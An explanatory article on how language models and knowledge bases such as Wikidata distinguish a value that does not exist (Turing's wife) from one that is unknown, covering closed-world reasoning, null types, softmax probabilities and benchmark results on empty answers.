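# How language models represent and report that a fact does not exist

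## Facts that do not exist and facts that are not known

Alan Turing (1912–1954), the English mathematician, never married. In early 1941 he proposed to Joan Clarke, who worked with him on German naval ciphers at Bletchley Park, but he broke off the engagement by the middle of that year. The correct answer to "Who was Turing's wife?" is therefore that he had none, and no further research could find a name.

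Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not always say so when a fact does not exist. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, named a wife for Alan Turing, whereas the public database Wikidata explicitly lists his spouse as "no value". A model may make this error because it has no internal representation of "there is none", or because it has one that does not affect its answer. To study either possibility, researchers first have to distinguish "there is none" from several similar cases.

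### Six cases and their ideal answers

A simple fact has a subject (France), a relation (capital) and a value (Paris). When someone asks for the value, six situations are possible.

| Case | Example question | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known value | What is Alan Turing's birthplace? | London. |
| Value unknown to everyone | How many hairs did Turing have on his head on the day he died? | There was a number, but nobody recorded it. |
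| Value unknown to this model | What is Adam Kalai's birthday? | I don't know his birthday. |
| Absent value | Who was Turing's wife? | He had none; he never married. |
| Property that cannot apply | What is the capital of Albert Einstein? | Einstein was a person, and people do not have capitals. |
| Non-existent subject | What are the symptoms of bixonimania? | There is no such disease; researchers made it up. |

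In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The true date is in autumn, and anyone with the right document could look it up.

Gaps of this kind are very common. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) drew 791,060 facts, most of them obscure, from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five openly available models about each one, in Arabic and in English, eight times. They counted a fact as known if at least three quarters of the usable answers were right, as weakly known if at least one quarter were, and as unknown below that. Between 67 and 93 per cent of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language. "Unknown" here describes what a model produces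 under a certain kind of questioning, and a different wording might in principle draw out the answer. That seems a small concern in this study, because for 91 to 98 per cent of the unknown facts the right answer never appeared in any of the eight attempts.

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, draws the line between a model's ignorance and everyone's ignorance formally. For a piece of knowledge *k*, let *Q* be the set of question-and-answer pairs (*q*, *a*) that express it. The knowledge is unknown to a particular model if *Q* has members but the model gives every correct answer a probability below some threshold ε, so that P(*a* | *q*) < ε for all the pairs. It is unknown to everyone if *Q* is empty. (The formula is slightly awkward, because the survey starts from the set of things humans know and then finds the unknown ones inside it.)

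People know that Turing never married, so *Q* is not empty in his case. It contains at least one pair, the question about his wife and the answer that he had none. A model can learn or miss this absence like any other fact. For some obscure person of the twelfth century, perhaps nobody now knows whether there was a spouse, so neither a name nor "there was none" is a safe reply.

*Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (Veseli, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) gives the capital of Einstein as an example of a gap that a program for completing databases should not try to fill. As in the Turing case, no value exists, but the grounds for saying so differ. Turing could have married, so one needs to know something about his life to rule out a wife. Knowing that Einstein was a human being is enough to rule out a capital. Everyday record-keeping often blurs a related distinction,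 since "n/a" on a form can mean "not applicable" or "not available".

It is hard to establish that a thing does not exist. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 invented names, including "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only names with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents and treated those as non-existent. A missing name could still refer to something real, but the inference is reasonable with so large a collection. Mentions of a thing also prove little about whether it exists. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how a team of researchers published information about an invented condition, bixonimania, and chatbots went on to describe it as real.

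### Denying existence and admitting ignorance

If someone asks who a person's spouse is, the answer "There is none" is a claim about the world. Its truth does not depend on who says it, and a marriage certificate could prove it false. Such a claim can also be true now and become false later. Razniewski and colleagues, writing in 2021, gave the first woman on the moon as an example of an absent value, but there will be an answer if a woman lands there. "I do not know" describes the speaker's knowledge. The marriage certificate would not prove that statement false, only that the speaker had not seen the certificate.

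The two replies therefore need different support. Someone who denies that Turing had a wife should have a source that would have mentioned a wife, such as a full biography, while someone who admits ignorance needs no evidence about Turing. The admission can still be wrong about what the speaker knows, and models do not admit ignorance consistently. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1, a model from Meta, admitted ignorance on 51.5 per cent of the facts it did not know when the question was in Arabic, and on 5 per cent when it was in English.

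In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the event, and it replied, "That didn't happen." That version's training data ended in September 2024, so an accurate reply would have been that it had no information about recent events. The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) disputes that old data explain the failure, because two days after the attack ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. The article attributes the failure to erratic decisions about when to search. On either explanation, ChatGPT denied the event when it only lacked evidence of it. Perplexity, a rival service, correctly dated its information to late 2025, but in the same answer suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation.

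The opposite error, reporting a nonexistent fact as unknown, does less obvious damage. Suppose a family historian asks a chatbot who the wife of Alan Turing, who never married, was, and it replies, "I don't know who Turing's wife was." The reply accurately reports the chatbot's state if it has no name to give. But the historian will reasonably conclude that there was a wife, write "unknown" in the family tree and keep looking.

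### What a question takes for granted

The historian's mistake starts with the wording of the question. A presupposition is something taken for granted in asking a question. Asking "Who was Turing's wife?", for example, presupposes that he had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, in which one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. "Turing's wife was a mathematician" can be true or false only if there was a wife. Bertrand Russell had earlier argued that a sentence about the present King of France is false because it contains the claim that such a king exists, whereas Strawson held that it can be neither true nor false.

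Presuppositions survive when a speaker negates a statement or turns it into a question. A bare "no" is therefore a poor answer to "Was Turing's wife a mathematician?" One can defend it as literally correct, because no such woman was a mathematician, but most listeners will infer that Turing had a wife with some other occupation. To remove the presupposition, the answerer has to deny it outright, as in the encyclopedia's example about a theft of tarts: "Certainly not: there is no knave here."

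The form of a question matters when researchers test models. Jung and Gonen asked about each invented name in several ways. "Where did X take place?" presupposes that X happened, whereas "Does X exist?" does not.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and put the share with a false presupposition at about 13 per cent. The sample is small, and the rate may well be higher in medicine or law, where people who ask often know little of the subject. Still, most questions presuppose nothing false, and a model that challenges too many of them will deny things that are true. Wang and colleagues tested for this by giving models single presuppositions taken from questions about cancer and asking whether each was true. With no documents to consult, Google's Gemini-3-Flash rejected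 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better on simpler presuppositions built from Wikidata, accepting 222 of 300 true ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models tend to reject whatever they cannot verify, treating unconfirmed claims as false.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the older model that Veseli and colleagues studied, has about 29,000 of them. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. BERT does this for a gap in a sentence, while the models behind chatbots do it for the next token. The resulting probabilities for the next token, which add up to one, are called the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model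 again, until the answer is complete. A chatbot's model must produce a denial by the same process as a name, using ordinary words such as "never" or "nobody".

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large collection of numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model's distribution approximates that of a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with suitable responses. Next, according to Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), developers usually tune the model on human preferences between responses, and more recently on problems whose answers a program can check. Their paper, *AbstentionBench*, found that these later stages generally made a model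 more likely to abstain from questions it should not answer, except when the question came with too little context.

At each layer, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. Researchers can read these before the model produces any of its answer, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from the activations. Aijaz and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the end of each question to distinguish facts the model knew from facts it did not. It scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Every question had an answer in Wikipedia, so the probe detected whether the model knew the answer. A test of whether a probe can detect that no answer exists would need questions like the one about Turing's wife.

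### Names for what comes out

People often call a confident false answer a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note that the word is also commonly used for output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. Their definition covers both inventing a wife for Turing and denying a real event, as in the reply "That didn't happen" about Maduro.

A fabrication is a specific value or description given for something that does not exist or that the model does not know. Any name given for Alan Turing's wife is a fabrication, because he never married. So are the three incorrect titles that three chatbots gave when Kalai and colleagues asked each for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. A fabrication can be true by luck, since a guessed birthday will be right about once in 365 tries. A denial of existence asserts that there is no such value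 or subject, and may be right or wrong. Abstention means declining to give a value, for any reason.

"Abstention" is a broad term, which limits what many published scores can show. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it doesn't answer directly but instead says "I don't know", expresses doubt or points out what makes the question unanswerable. They group questions whose answers nobody knows separately from questions with false premises. But their judge, a language model, labels each response only as abstention or not, so "I don't know" and "he never married" can both count as abstention. Jung and Gonen's judge also decides only whether a response abstains.

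*Jev in Medicine* (2026) used a multiple-choice test that offers "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer" as separate options. The test includes 100 questions about an organ that does not exist, and Jev, the model tested, had no warning that some questions might be unanswerable. Jev chose a substantive medical answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" 10 times. A judge checking only for abstention could have combined the last two groups and reported 48 abstentions. Neither option quite fits a fictional organ, since "None of the above" can suggest that the right answer is missing from the list, and the test has no option for "there is no such organ".

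## How knowledge bases record that a value does not exist

A knowledge base stores facts in a form that software can look up. Most large ones store each fact as a triple of subject, property (or relation) and value, such as (Alan Turing, place of birth, London). Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers edit, has entries for more than 100 million subjects, which it calls items.

Nearly all of these triples are positive, meaning they record what is true and not what is false. If software looks for Turing's spouse and finds no triple, he may never have married, or he may have married and nobody has entered it. The software therefore needs a rule for interpreting a missing triple.

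### Closed and open worlds

Reiter named the two basic rules in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published in a book in 1978 and usually cited by that year). The closed-world assumption treats whatever a source does not state or imply as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Reiter's example of a closed world is an airline's database. The airline records all its flights, so if there is no entry for flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, users can conclude that flight 103 does not fly that route.

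A second example shows why the rule is useful. A school has four teachers, *a* to *d*, and three students, *A* to *C*. Its database lists four facts: *a* teaches *A* and *B*, *b* teaches *B*, and *c* teaches *C*. If asked who does not teach *B*, most people would answer *c* and *d*. Under the open-world assumption, the database returns nobody, because no entry rules out that *c* or *d* teaches *B*. To get the expected answer, the school would have to enter the negative facts too, and even in this small example there are eight, twice as many as the positive ones.

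The closed-world assumption supplies the negative facts without anyone entering them. It extends a database *D* to

*D* ∪ {¬*P*(*t*) : *D* ⊬ *P*(*t*)},

where *P* is a property, *t* is a set of things it might relate, and *D* ⊬ *P*(*t*) means that *P*(*t*) does not follow from *D*. In words, the rule adds the denial of every simple fact that the database cannot prove.

Programming languages such as Prolog do something similar through negation as failure. The program tries every way of proving a statement true, and if all of them fail, it treats the statement as false. For example, if it cannot prove that Turing married, it concludes that he did not. This is correct for Turing, but the program would conclude the same about a married man whose marriage record had been lost.

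Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but he thought that most applications met this condition. That was plausible for the timetables and inventories he had in mind, but not for an encyclopedic collection that volunteers fill in over time.

Reiter also showed that the rule can produce contradictions. Suppose a database states that *a* or *b* has some property, but not which. The database doesn't prove that *a* has the property or that *b* does, so under the rule neither has it, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, which is roughly one that contains no "either this or that" statements between positive facts. A plain list of triples avoids such contradictions, but they become possible once someone adds an entry meaning "there is a value, but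 we don't know which".

### Rules between the two extremes

The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes both the open-world and closed-world assumptions as extreme. An open-world knowledge base with only positive triples can never answer "no", while a closed-world one answers "no" even when its editors have not yet added the fact.

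The local closed-world assumption treats missing facts as false only in the parts of a source that someone has declared complete, and treats other missing facts as unknown. For instance, a university could declare its list of enrolled students complete without claiming to know all their hobbies.

The partial completeness assumption needs no declarations. If a knowledge base lists at least one value of a property for a subject, software using the assumption treats the list as complete. If it lists none, the software draws no conclusion. For example, if the only award on someone's record is the Franklin Medal, the software concludes that the person won no others, but if the record has no entry for pets, it doesn't conclude that the person has none. According to the survey, the assumption often holds in real knowledge bases.

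Three records show how these rules differ in practice:

- Alan Turing's spouse has the entry "no value".
- William Shakespeare's date of birth has the entry "unknown value", because the information has not survived. Wikidata's own guidance uses this example.
- The computer scientist Yann LeCun has one citizenship, French. That was the state of Wikidata when Razniewski and colleagues looked in 2021, although LeCun is also a US citizen.

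| Question | Truth | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world | Partial completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was Turing's wife? | He had none | None | None | None | None |
| When was Shakespeare born? | On a date nobody knows | On no date (wrong) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Is LeCun a US citizen? | Yes | No (wrong) | Unknown | Unknown | No (wrong) |

All four rules give the right answer about Turing. If an editor deleted the "no value" entry, the closed-world assumption would still return "none", as it would for any married man whose wife is missing from the database. The other three rules would return "unknown".

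Shakespeare's case is a practical example of Reiter's contradiction. The "unknown value" entry means that he was born on one of many possible dates. No particular date follows from the database, so under the closed-world assumption every date is false and he has no birth date, which contradicts the entry. The partial completeness assumption avoids this error because no actual date is recorded. Software that counted the placeholder as a recorded value would make the same mistake.

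The error comes from treating a list with one value as complete, even though everything in LeCun's record was true. That is harmless for a place of birth, since nobody has two, but many people have two citizenships. The local closed-world assumption avoids this error only because nobody had declared the list of LeCun's citizenships complete. Its answer, "unknown", correctly describes what the database contained but is less useful than "yes". The same choice of rule arises when a language model answers from a record, and researchers have tested whether models follow the rule they are given.

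### Wikidata's three kinds of entry

Wikidata works under the open-world assumption, but its editors can record more than positive facts. According to Wikimedia, the organisation behind it, every entry is one of three types, named *value*, *somevalue* and *novalue* in the software.

| Type | Example | Meaning | Form in the web's standard format for triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | LeCun, citizenship, France | LeCun is a citizen of France | A link to the item for France |
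| somevalue | Shakespeare, date of birth | He was born on some date | A blank node, which stands for something without naming it |
| novalue | Turing, spouse | Nobody was his spouse | Membership of the class of things that have no spouse |

In logical notation, *somevalue* means ∃*x* spouse(*s*, *x*), or "there is an *x* who is the spouse of *s*", and *novalue* means ¬∃*x* spouse(*s*, *x*), or "there is no such *x*". Although these are opposites, they look very similar in JSON, the text format in which Wikimedia distributes the data. Every entry has a type field, but only a *value* entry also has a field for the value. A program that reads the value field and ignores the type therefore can't distinguish Shakespeare's unknown birthday from Turing's nonexistent wife.

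No entry type covers a case where nobody knows whether a value exists, such as whether an obscure medieval person ever married. The editor's only accurate option is to leave the property out, which makes the entry look the same as if no editor had looked for a value.

Wikidata's editing pages label *somevalue* "unknown value", although it means only that a value exists, not that nobody knows it. Wikimedia's developers described the label as ambiguous on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where they track their work, and a thread there, *Investigate common qualifiers for "unknown value" statement main snaks*, reports how editors had used it. Of 57,564 entries giving a publication's publisher as "unknown value", 56,081 had the publisher's name attached as a note, because the publisher did not yet have a Wikidata item to link to. For dates of birth and death, the label usually did mean that the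 date was unknown, sometimes with a note of the earliest or latest possible date. Anyone using these entries to collect examples of things nobody knows would need to filter them first.

Editors also confuse *somevalue* with *novalue*. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* (2024) gives the example of *Les amours de Cartouche*, an anonymous eighteenth-century literary work. An editor entered its author as *novalue*, presumably to mark it as anonymous, but this literally means that nobody wrote it. Other errors come from automatic imports. For example, a painting called *Marshy Landscape* has *novalue* for its catalogue code, probably because the original database had an empty field.

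Some such mistakes are easy to detect. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *New constraint type for type of snak*, a contributor asked for a check that would reject *novalue* for properties such as date of birth, since everybody was born. Another contributor replied that *novalue* might be right for fictional or religious figures. This check would not help with spouses, because some people have none.

### Codd's two nulls

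Designers of relational databases faced the same problem earlier. These databases store data in tables, and a null marks a cell without a value. Edgar F. Codd, who invented the relational model, distinguished two kinds of null in *The Relational Model for Database Management* (1990). One marks a missing value for a property that applies, such as an employee's salary that nobody has entered. The other marks a value that is missing because the property doesn't apply, such as the sales commission of an employee who doesn't work in sales.

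Codd's applicable null is close to Wikidata's *somevalue*, and his inapplicable null is close to *novalue*. Neither scheme distinguishes a value that could have existed from one that could not. An inapplicable null could stand for Turing's wife or for Einstein's capital. Wikidata editors use *novalue* both for the original language of a silent film, which has no dialogue, and for the children of Elizabeth I, who had none but could have.

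SQL, the standard language for querying such databases, uses a single null for both of Codd's cases. Much of the world's structured data therefore lacks even this distinction.

### How rare explicit negatives are

Published counts of Wikidata's no-value statements disagree. The survey by Razniewski and colleagues gives 20,600, which is almost certainly too low. The revised text of *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2020) gives 135,000 for August 2021, and the cultural heritage study found 50,611 among films, recordings and other audio-visual works alone. The survey also reports 20,400 statements that editors had marked as deprecated, but the heritage study found 721,870 of those in a random sample of about 1.2 million items. The survey's figures probably cover only part of Wikidata.

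No-value statements are rare by any of these counts. The same random sample contained 3,857 of them among 61.8 million statements, or about one in 16,000. Scaling the sample up to 100 million items would give a little over 300,000 in total. This estimate is rough because the sample came only from the 100 largest classes of item.

*Novalue* entries are also concentrated in a few properties. Arnaout and colleagues found that two properties accounted for 53 per cent of the 2021 total. One was "country", which editors had set to *novalue* almost exclusively for geographical features in Antarctica. The other was "follows", where *novalue* means that a work is not a sequel. Entries like the one for Turing's spouse are among the remaining 47 per cent.

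Wikidata's deleted statements also yield few negative facts. Arnaout and colleagues examined 1,000 statements about people that editors had deleted during 2017, reasoning that a deleted statement might be false. More than 82 per cent were rewordings or reorganisations, and another 15 per cent were back a year later. Only 3 per cent were real negatives, and most of those were minor corrections to things like birth dates.

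### Choosing which negatives to store

A knowledge base cannot store every negative statement. With 100 million items, a single property such as "spouse" has 10¹⁶ possible pairs of items, and nearly all of them are false. Most of these negatives are also useless. For example, Stephen Hawking studied at four institutions, and there is no use in listing the thousands where he did not study.

Arnaout and colleagues distinguish three forms of negative statement, which differ in how much they rule out:

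- A grounded negative denies one triple, as in "Bruce Willis was not born in the US".
- A universal negative denies every value of a property, as in "Leonardo DiCaprio has never been married". Wikidata's *novalue* has this form.
- A conditional negative denies every value of a certain sort, as in "Einstein never studied at a US university".

One universal negative can replace a vast number of grounded ones. Turing's *novalue* entry rules out every possible wife at once.

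Arnaout and colleagues find negatives worth storing by comparing each subject with its peers. For Hawking, the method collects similar people, such as other famous physicists, counts how often each property and value occurs among them, and removes whatever Hawking's record contains. It ranks the remaining candidate negatives by features such as frequency and unexpectedness. Hawking's lack of a Nobel Prize in Physics ranks high because several of his peers won one, while his lack of an Academy Award ranks low because hardly any physicist has won one.

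A candidate may still be true but missing from the database, so the method keeps it only if the subject has another value for the same property. This is the partial completeness assumption again. Hawking's record lists other awards, so the method treats the missing Nobel Prize as one he did not win. The record lists no hobbies, so the method does not conclude that reading was not one of his hobbies. The survey reports that this filter raised the accuracy of the negatives by 27 per cent. In a later test with crowd workers, 81 per cent of the method's negatives were correct and 44 per cent were noteworthy. A refined version, which compares a person with earlier holders of the same prize or position, raised these figures to 91 and 54 per cent.

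*Wikinegata* (Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) compared 600,000 popular Wikidata items with their peers and stored about 681 million negative statements. The total covers three ways of choosing peers, so some statements probably appear more than once. For example, the method concluded that Stephen Hawking was not a US citizen because his record listed only British citizenship, while Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer were US citizens. This is correct, but the same reasoning would have produced a false negative statement from LeCun's record in 2021, because it also listed only one citizenship and many of his peers are American.

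The filter cannot support a universal negative such as "Turing had no wife", because a person with no listed spouse has no other value of "spouse" on record. The method's only evidence is that Turing's record lists no spouse, while his peers' records usually do. The Wikinegata website therefore provides a Google search so that users can check each universal negative themselves.

Stored negatives can also go out of date. "Leonardo DiCaprio has not won an Oscar" was true until 2016. Wikinegata checks its negatives against the current version of Wikidata whenever someone runs a query, so it catches changes that editors have already entered.

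### Completeness statements

Editors can record which parts of a knowledge base are complete instead of storing negatives. A completeness statement picks out a pattern, such as (Marie Curie, advised, anyone), and asserts that the knowledge base contains exactly the true triples that match it. If this pattern is complete and the knowledge base lists eight students, then Curie did not advise Louis de Broglie or anyone else outside the list. A single statement supports any number of negatives and provides the declaration that the local closed-world assumption requires.

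A no-value statement is a special case of declaring a list complete, in which the list is empty. For example, declaring Turing's empty list of spouses complete has the same effect as entering *novalue*.

Counts can also show whether a list is complete. If a source reports that Curie had two children and the knowledge base lists two, the list is complete. If the source reports that she received 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, about 95 per cent are missing. The survey by Razniewski and colleagues found both counts and direct statements of completeness on ordinary websites, including notes on the film site IMDb that a cast list is complete. Both work only for properties with clear limits. A list of Einstein's hobbies would include playing the violin, but no one could declare it complete without first deciding whether going for walks is a hobby.

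Since people write few completeness statements, researchers have tried to infer them. One method looks for obligatory properties, which every member of a class must have. Everyone has a date of birth, so a record without one is incomplete, but a person with no recorded spouse may be unmarried. The method can identify obligatory properties from incomplete data by checking whether the share of subjects with a recorded value changes between subclasses. For example, royal consorts have a recorded spouse far more often than women in general, so being married cannot be obligatory for women. On Wikidata and YAGO, another large knowledge base, the method was right about 80 per cent of the properties it classed as obligatory and found 40 per cent of all obligatory properties.

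Another approach combines several weak clues that a list is complete, such as whether the subject is famous and whether the list has stopped growing. It was trained on hand-checked cases and predicted completeness with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 90 to 100 per cent for nearly all of the ten properties tested. The exception was "spouse", because even with all the clues together it was hard to predict whether someone had more spouses than the knowledge base listed.

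## How a language model gives probability to a value that does not exist

To find out what a language model contains about Turing's spouse, a researcher has to supply some text and look at the probabilities the model assigns to what comes next, because the model has no *novalue* entry to look up.

### From scores to probabilities

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

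P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero, however low its score. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Imagine a vocabulary of only three tokens, in which "Joan" scores 5, "Sara" scores 2 and "never" scores −3. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.05, which gives probabilities of 95.2, 4.7 and 0.03 per cent. (Chatbot software often drops the least probable tokens before it picks one, but it then divides their share among the rest.)

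The probabilities that a language model gives to the possible tokens at a position always add up to one, even when no token would be right. If training makes one name less probable, the other tokens together become more probable by the same amount. Veseli and colleagues kept the ten most probable tokens that BERT gave for each gap. The same procedure would return ten candidates for the capital of Albert Einstein, even though a person has no capital.

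The probability of a longer text follows from the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

A sentence can therefore be extremely improbable as a whole while its last word is very probable given the words before it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the training data contain ten million sentences that begin with "Alan Turing" and continue as follows.

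| Continuation | Sentences (invented) |
|---|---|
| never married | 3,000 |
| 's wife was named Joan | 3 |
| 's wife was named Sara | 1 |
| 's wife was named (some other name) | 5 |
| 's wife was named (something that isn't a name) | 1 |
| anything else | 9,996,990 |

A model that matched these frequencies would give "'s wife was named" a probability of one in a million after "Alan Turing", and "Joan" a probability of 0.3 after that. Multiplying the two by the chain rule gives the sentence about Joan a probability of 0.0000003. "Alan Turing never married" has a probability of 0.0003, a thousand times as high. But someone who types "Alan Turing's wife was named" and looks only at the next word will see a probability of 0.3 for "Joan" and 0.9 for names in general.

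The opening words cause this, because people write them if they believe Turing had a wife or are writing a novel in which he has one. The 3,000 writers who know he never married have no reason to start a sentence that way, so the opening excludes nearly all the texts that contain the right information. The model's answer is correct as a prediction about text, because nine of the ten sentences with this opening continue with a name.

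Real training data may not contain the opening at all. The model's probabilities then depend on similar sentences about other people, nearly all of whom had wives, so names again get most of the probability.

Turing had no wife, whereas an obscure clerk might have had one whom no document in the training data names. After "His wife was named", a model would probably spread its probability over common first names for the clerk, and it might do much the same for Turing. The distribution therefore need not differ between a value that doesn't exist and one that is unknown. The model's probabilities could differ one step earlier, because the words "'s wife" should be rarer after Turing's name than after a married man's. This is weak evidence, because the words will also be rare after the name of anyone whose family life nobody writes about.

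### Room for a denial

A language model divides probability between "never married" and the names, since each is a possible string of words. After "Alan Turing's wife was named", "never married" gets very little, because a name is needed to complete the sentence grammatically. A denial would need clumsy wording, such as "nobody, because he never married".

A language model gives much more probability to the answer that Alan Turing had no wife when the question is neutral, such as "Did Alan Turing ever marry?", because "No" is a common way to begin the reply. "Who was Turing's wife?" still leaves that answer some probability. The question presupposes a wife, but the reply begins a new sentence, and in written dialogue the person replying often disagrees with the person asking.

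A denial is still at a disadvantage because it can be worded in many ways. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first word of a reply is "He" with a probability of 20 per cent, "Turing" 18, "Nobody" 12, "There" 10, "Joan" 25 and other names 15. If the first four always lead to a denial, such as "He never married" or "There was no wife", denials have a total probability of 60 per cent. Software that picks at random according to the probabilities would then produce a denial in 60 per cent of its replies, but software that always picks the most probable token would pick "Joan", and the model would go on to a surname.

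Instruction tuning on suitable denials can change these numbers, and nothing in the mathematics stops a model from answering "He never married".

### GPT-3 on Turing's wife

Razniewski and colleagues collected early examples of the problem in October 2021, using the largest version of GPT-3. They gave the model the opening of a sentence and recorded its most probable continuations.

| Opening or topic | GPT-3's continuation | Truth |
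|---|---|---|
| "Alan Turing was born in" | London (83%) | London |
| Yann LeCun's citizenship | France (67%), Canada (26%) | France and the US |
| "Alan Turing married" | Sara Lavington (21%) | He never married |
| "Alan Turing and his wife" | Sara Turing | This was his mother's name |
| "the first woman on the moon was" | Sally Ride, Eileen Collins and others | No woman had landed there |
| Awards that Turing won | Turing Award, with "Nobel Prize" and "the war" lower down | None of these |

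The wrong answers are words that often occur near the subject. Ride and Collins were astronauts, and the Turing Award has Turing's name in it.

Rejecting any answer below a certain probability would remove some of these errors, but it would also remove some correct answers. A cut-off of 30 per cent would reject both Sara Lavington and LeCun's Canadian citizenship, but also his American citizenship, which got a very low score. Razniewski and colleagues called setting such thresholds "a black art".

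Veseli and colleagues later set a threshold for each relation in BERT, choosing the lowest probability at which 90 per cent of the accepted answers were right. This worked for native languages, where BERT still recovered 61 per cent of the facts, but for places of death it recovered only about 9 in 100,000. They set the thresholds using only facts that were already in Wikidata, so every question had an answer. The thresholds therefore estimate how often a name is right when a right one exists, and Veseli and colleagues never tested them on people for whom any name would be wrong.

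Razniewski and colleagues concluded that language models "inherently lack awareness" of cases where no value exists. They also wrote in a table that a model "assigns probability to everything", which is true of any model that uses a softmax. The claim about awareness is empirical, and their examples are poor evidence for it. Every sentence opening they used for an absent value implied that the value existed, and "Alan Turing married" even asserts that he did marry. A model with perfect information about Turing's life might still complete these sentences with a name, for the reasons in the invented example above. A fairer test would let the model answer that no value exists.

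### Questions whose correct answer is an empty list

The LM-KBC challenge, a contest that began in 2022, provides such a test. Each system receives a subject and a relation and must use a language model to list all the correct values, of which there may be several, one or none. Fiji, for example, has no land borders, so the correct list of its neighbours is empty. The organisers measure precision (the share of listed values that are right) and recall (the share of right values that are listed), and combine the two into an F1 score.

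*Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes ProP, a system built on GPT-3 that won the 2022 track for models of any size. Each of its prompts began with four solved examples, including some with empty answers where the relation allowed them. For places of death, the examples paired Barack Obama and Elon Musk with empty lists, Ennio Morricone with Rome, and the musician Prince with Chanhassen.

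With these examples, GPT-3 reached an F1 score of 0.82 on 50 other people. About half of the 50 had no place of death, mostly because they were still alive. A system that always named a place could not have scored above roughly 0.5, so GPT-3 must have correctly returned nothing for at least about 16 people. This is strong evidence that the word "inherently" is wrong. GPT-3 had named a wife for Turing, but it could return an empty answer when the prompt included examples of empty answers.

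Alivanistos and colleagues also compared two ways of writing an empty answer in the examples: empty brackets and the word "None" inside brackets.

| Relation | Precision, empty brackets | Precision, "None" | Recall, empty brackets | Recall, "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's parent organisation | 0.587 | 0.767 | 0.600 | 0.780 |
| Country's neighbours | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.733 | 0.719 |
| Person's cause of death | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.590 |
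| Person's instrument | 0.547 | 0.600 | 0.508 | 0.561 |
| Person's place of death | 0.820 | 0.780 | 0.820 | 0.780 |

Empty brackets and the word "None" mean the same thing, so any difference in score comes from how probable GPT-3 made each one. With 50 subjects per relation, the change for places of death amounts to two people, which could easily be chance, and the change for parent organisations amounts to nine companies. About two thirds of the companies had no parent on record, so a program that always answered "None" would have scored about 0.68. GPT-3 scored lower than that with empty brackets and higher with "None".

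Offering "None" brought this gain but made the answers harder to interpret. Alivanistos and colleagues observed that the option made GPT-3 more likely to leave out uncertain answers. "None" could therefore mean that a company had no parent, or that no candidate was probable enough. GPT-3 gave an empty answer for the cause of Morricone's death and for the place where the novelist Rachel Caine died. Both had died in 2020, and GPT-3 did badly on recent events, so it may have treated them as living.

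The answer key is also weak because it came from Wikidata, which is incomplete. GPT-3 lost marks for naming Aston Martin Lagonda Global Holdings as the parent of Aston Martin Lagonda because the key listed no parent, although the holding company is real. But the key was correct when GPT-3 named Trinidad and Tobago as a neighbour of Barbados, which is an island.

### When "none" and "not known" count as the same answer

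In the 2025 contest, every system had to use Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for questions about 100 people's cities of death. The organisers' baseline had a precision of 0.08 because it named a city for nearly everyone. The winning system, which combined the answers from several chains of reasoning for each question, had a precision of 0.85.

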